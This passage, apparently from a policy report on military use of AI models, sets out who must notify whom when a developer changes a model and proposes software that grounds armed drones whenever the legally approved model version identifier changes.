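| Developer | Integrator, perhaps through a cloud company | The model will change on a given date | A contract, if it says so |
| Integrator | The army's project team | Which agents use the model, and how their results changed | A contract |
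| Project team | Testers and lawyers | The new error rate on howitzers | National policy, where it exists |
| Lawyers | Commander | Whether the approval still applies | National rules on legal review |
| Commander | Integrator and developer, through the project team | Mistakes that crews saw in the field | A contract, if security rules allow it |

If the developer says nothing, the people listed below it in the table have no information to pass on. The integrator can guard against this by recording the identifier of the model version that the lawyers approved and writing software that grounds the armed drones whenever the identifier changes. The software would be simple, but it would work only if the developer never changed a model without changing its identifier. An army with little bargaining power should first ask the developer to promise this, since the developer can keep the promise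 without revealing anything about its model or learning anything about the war.
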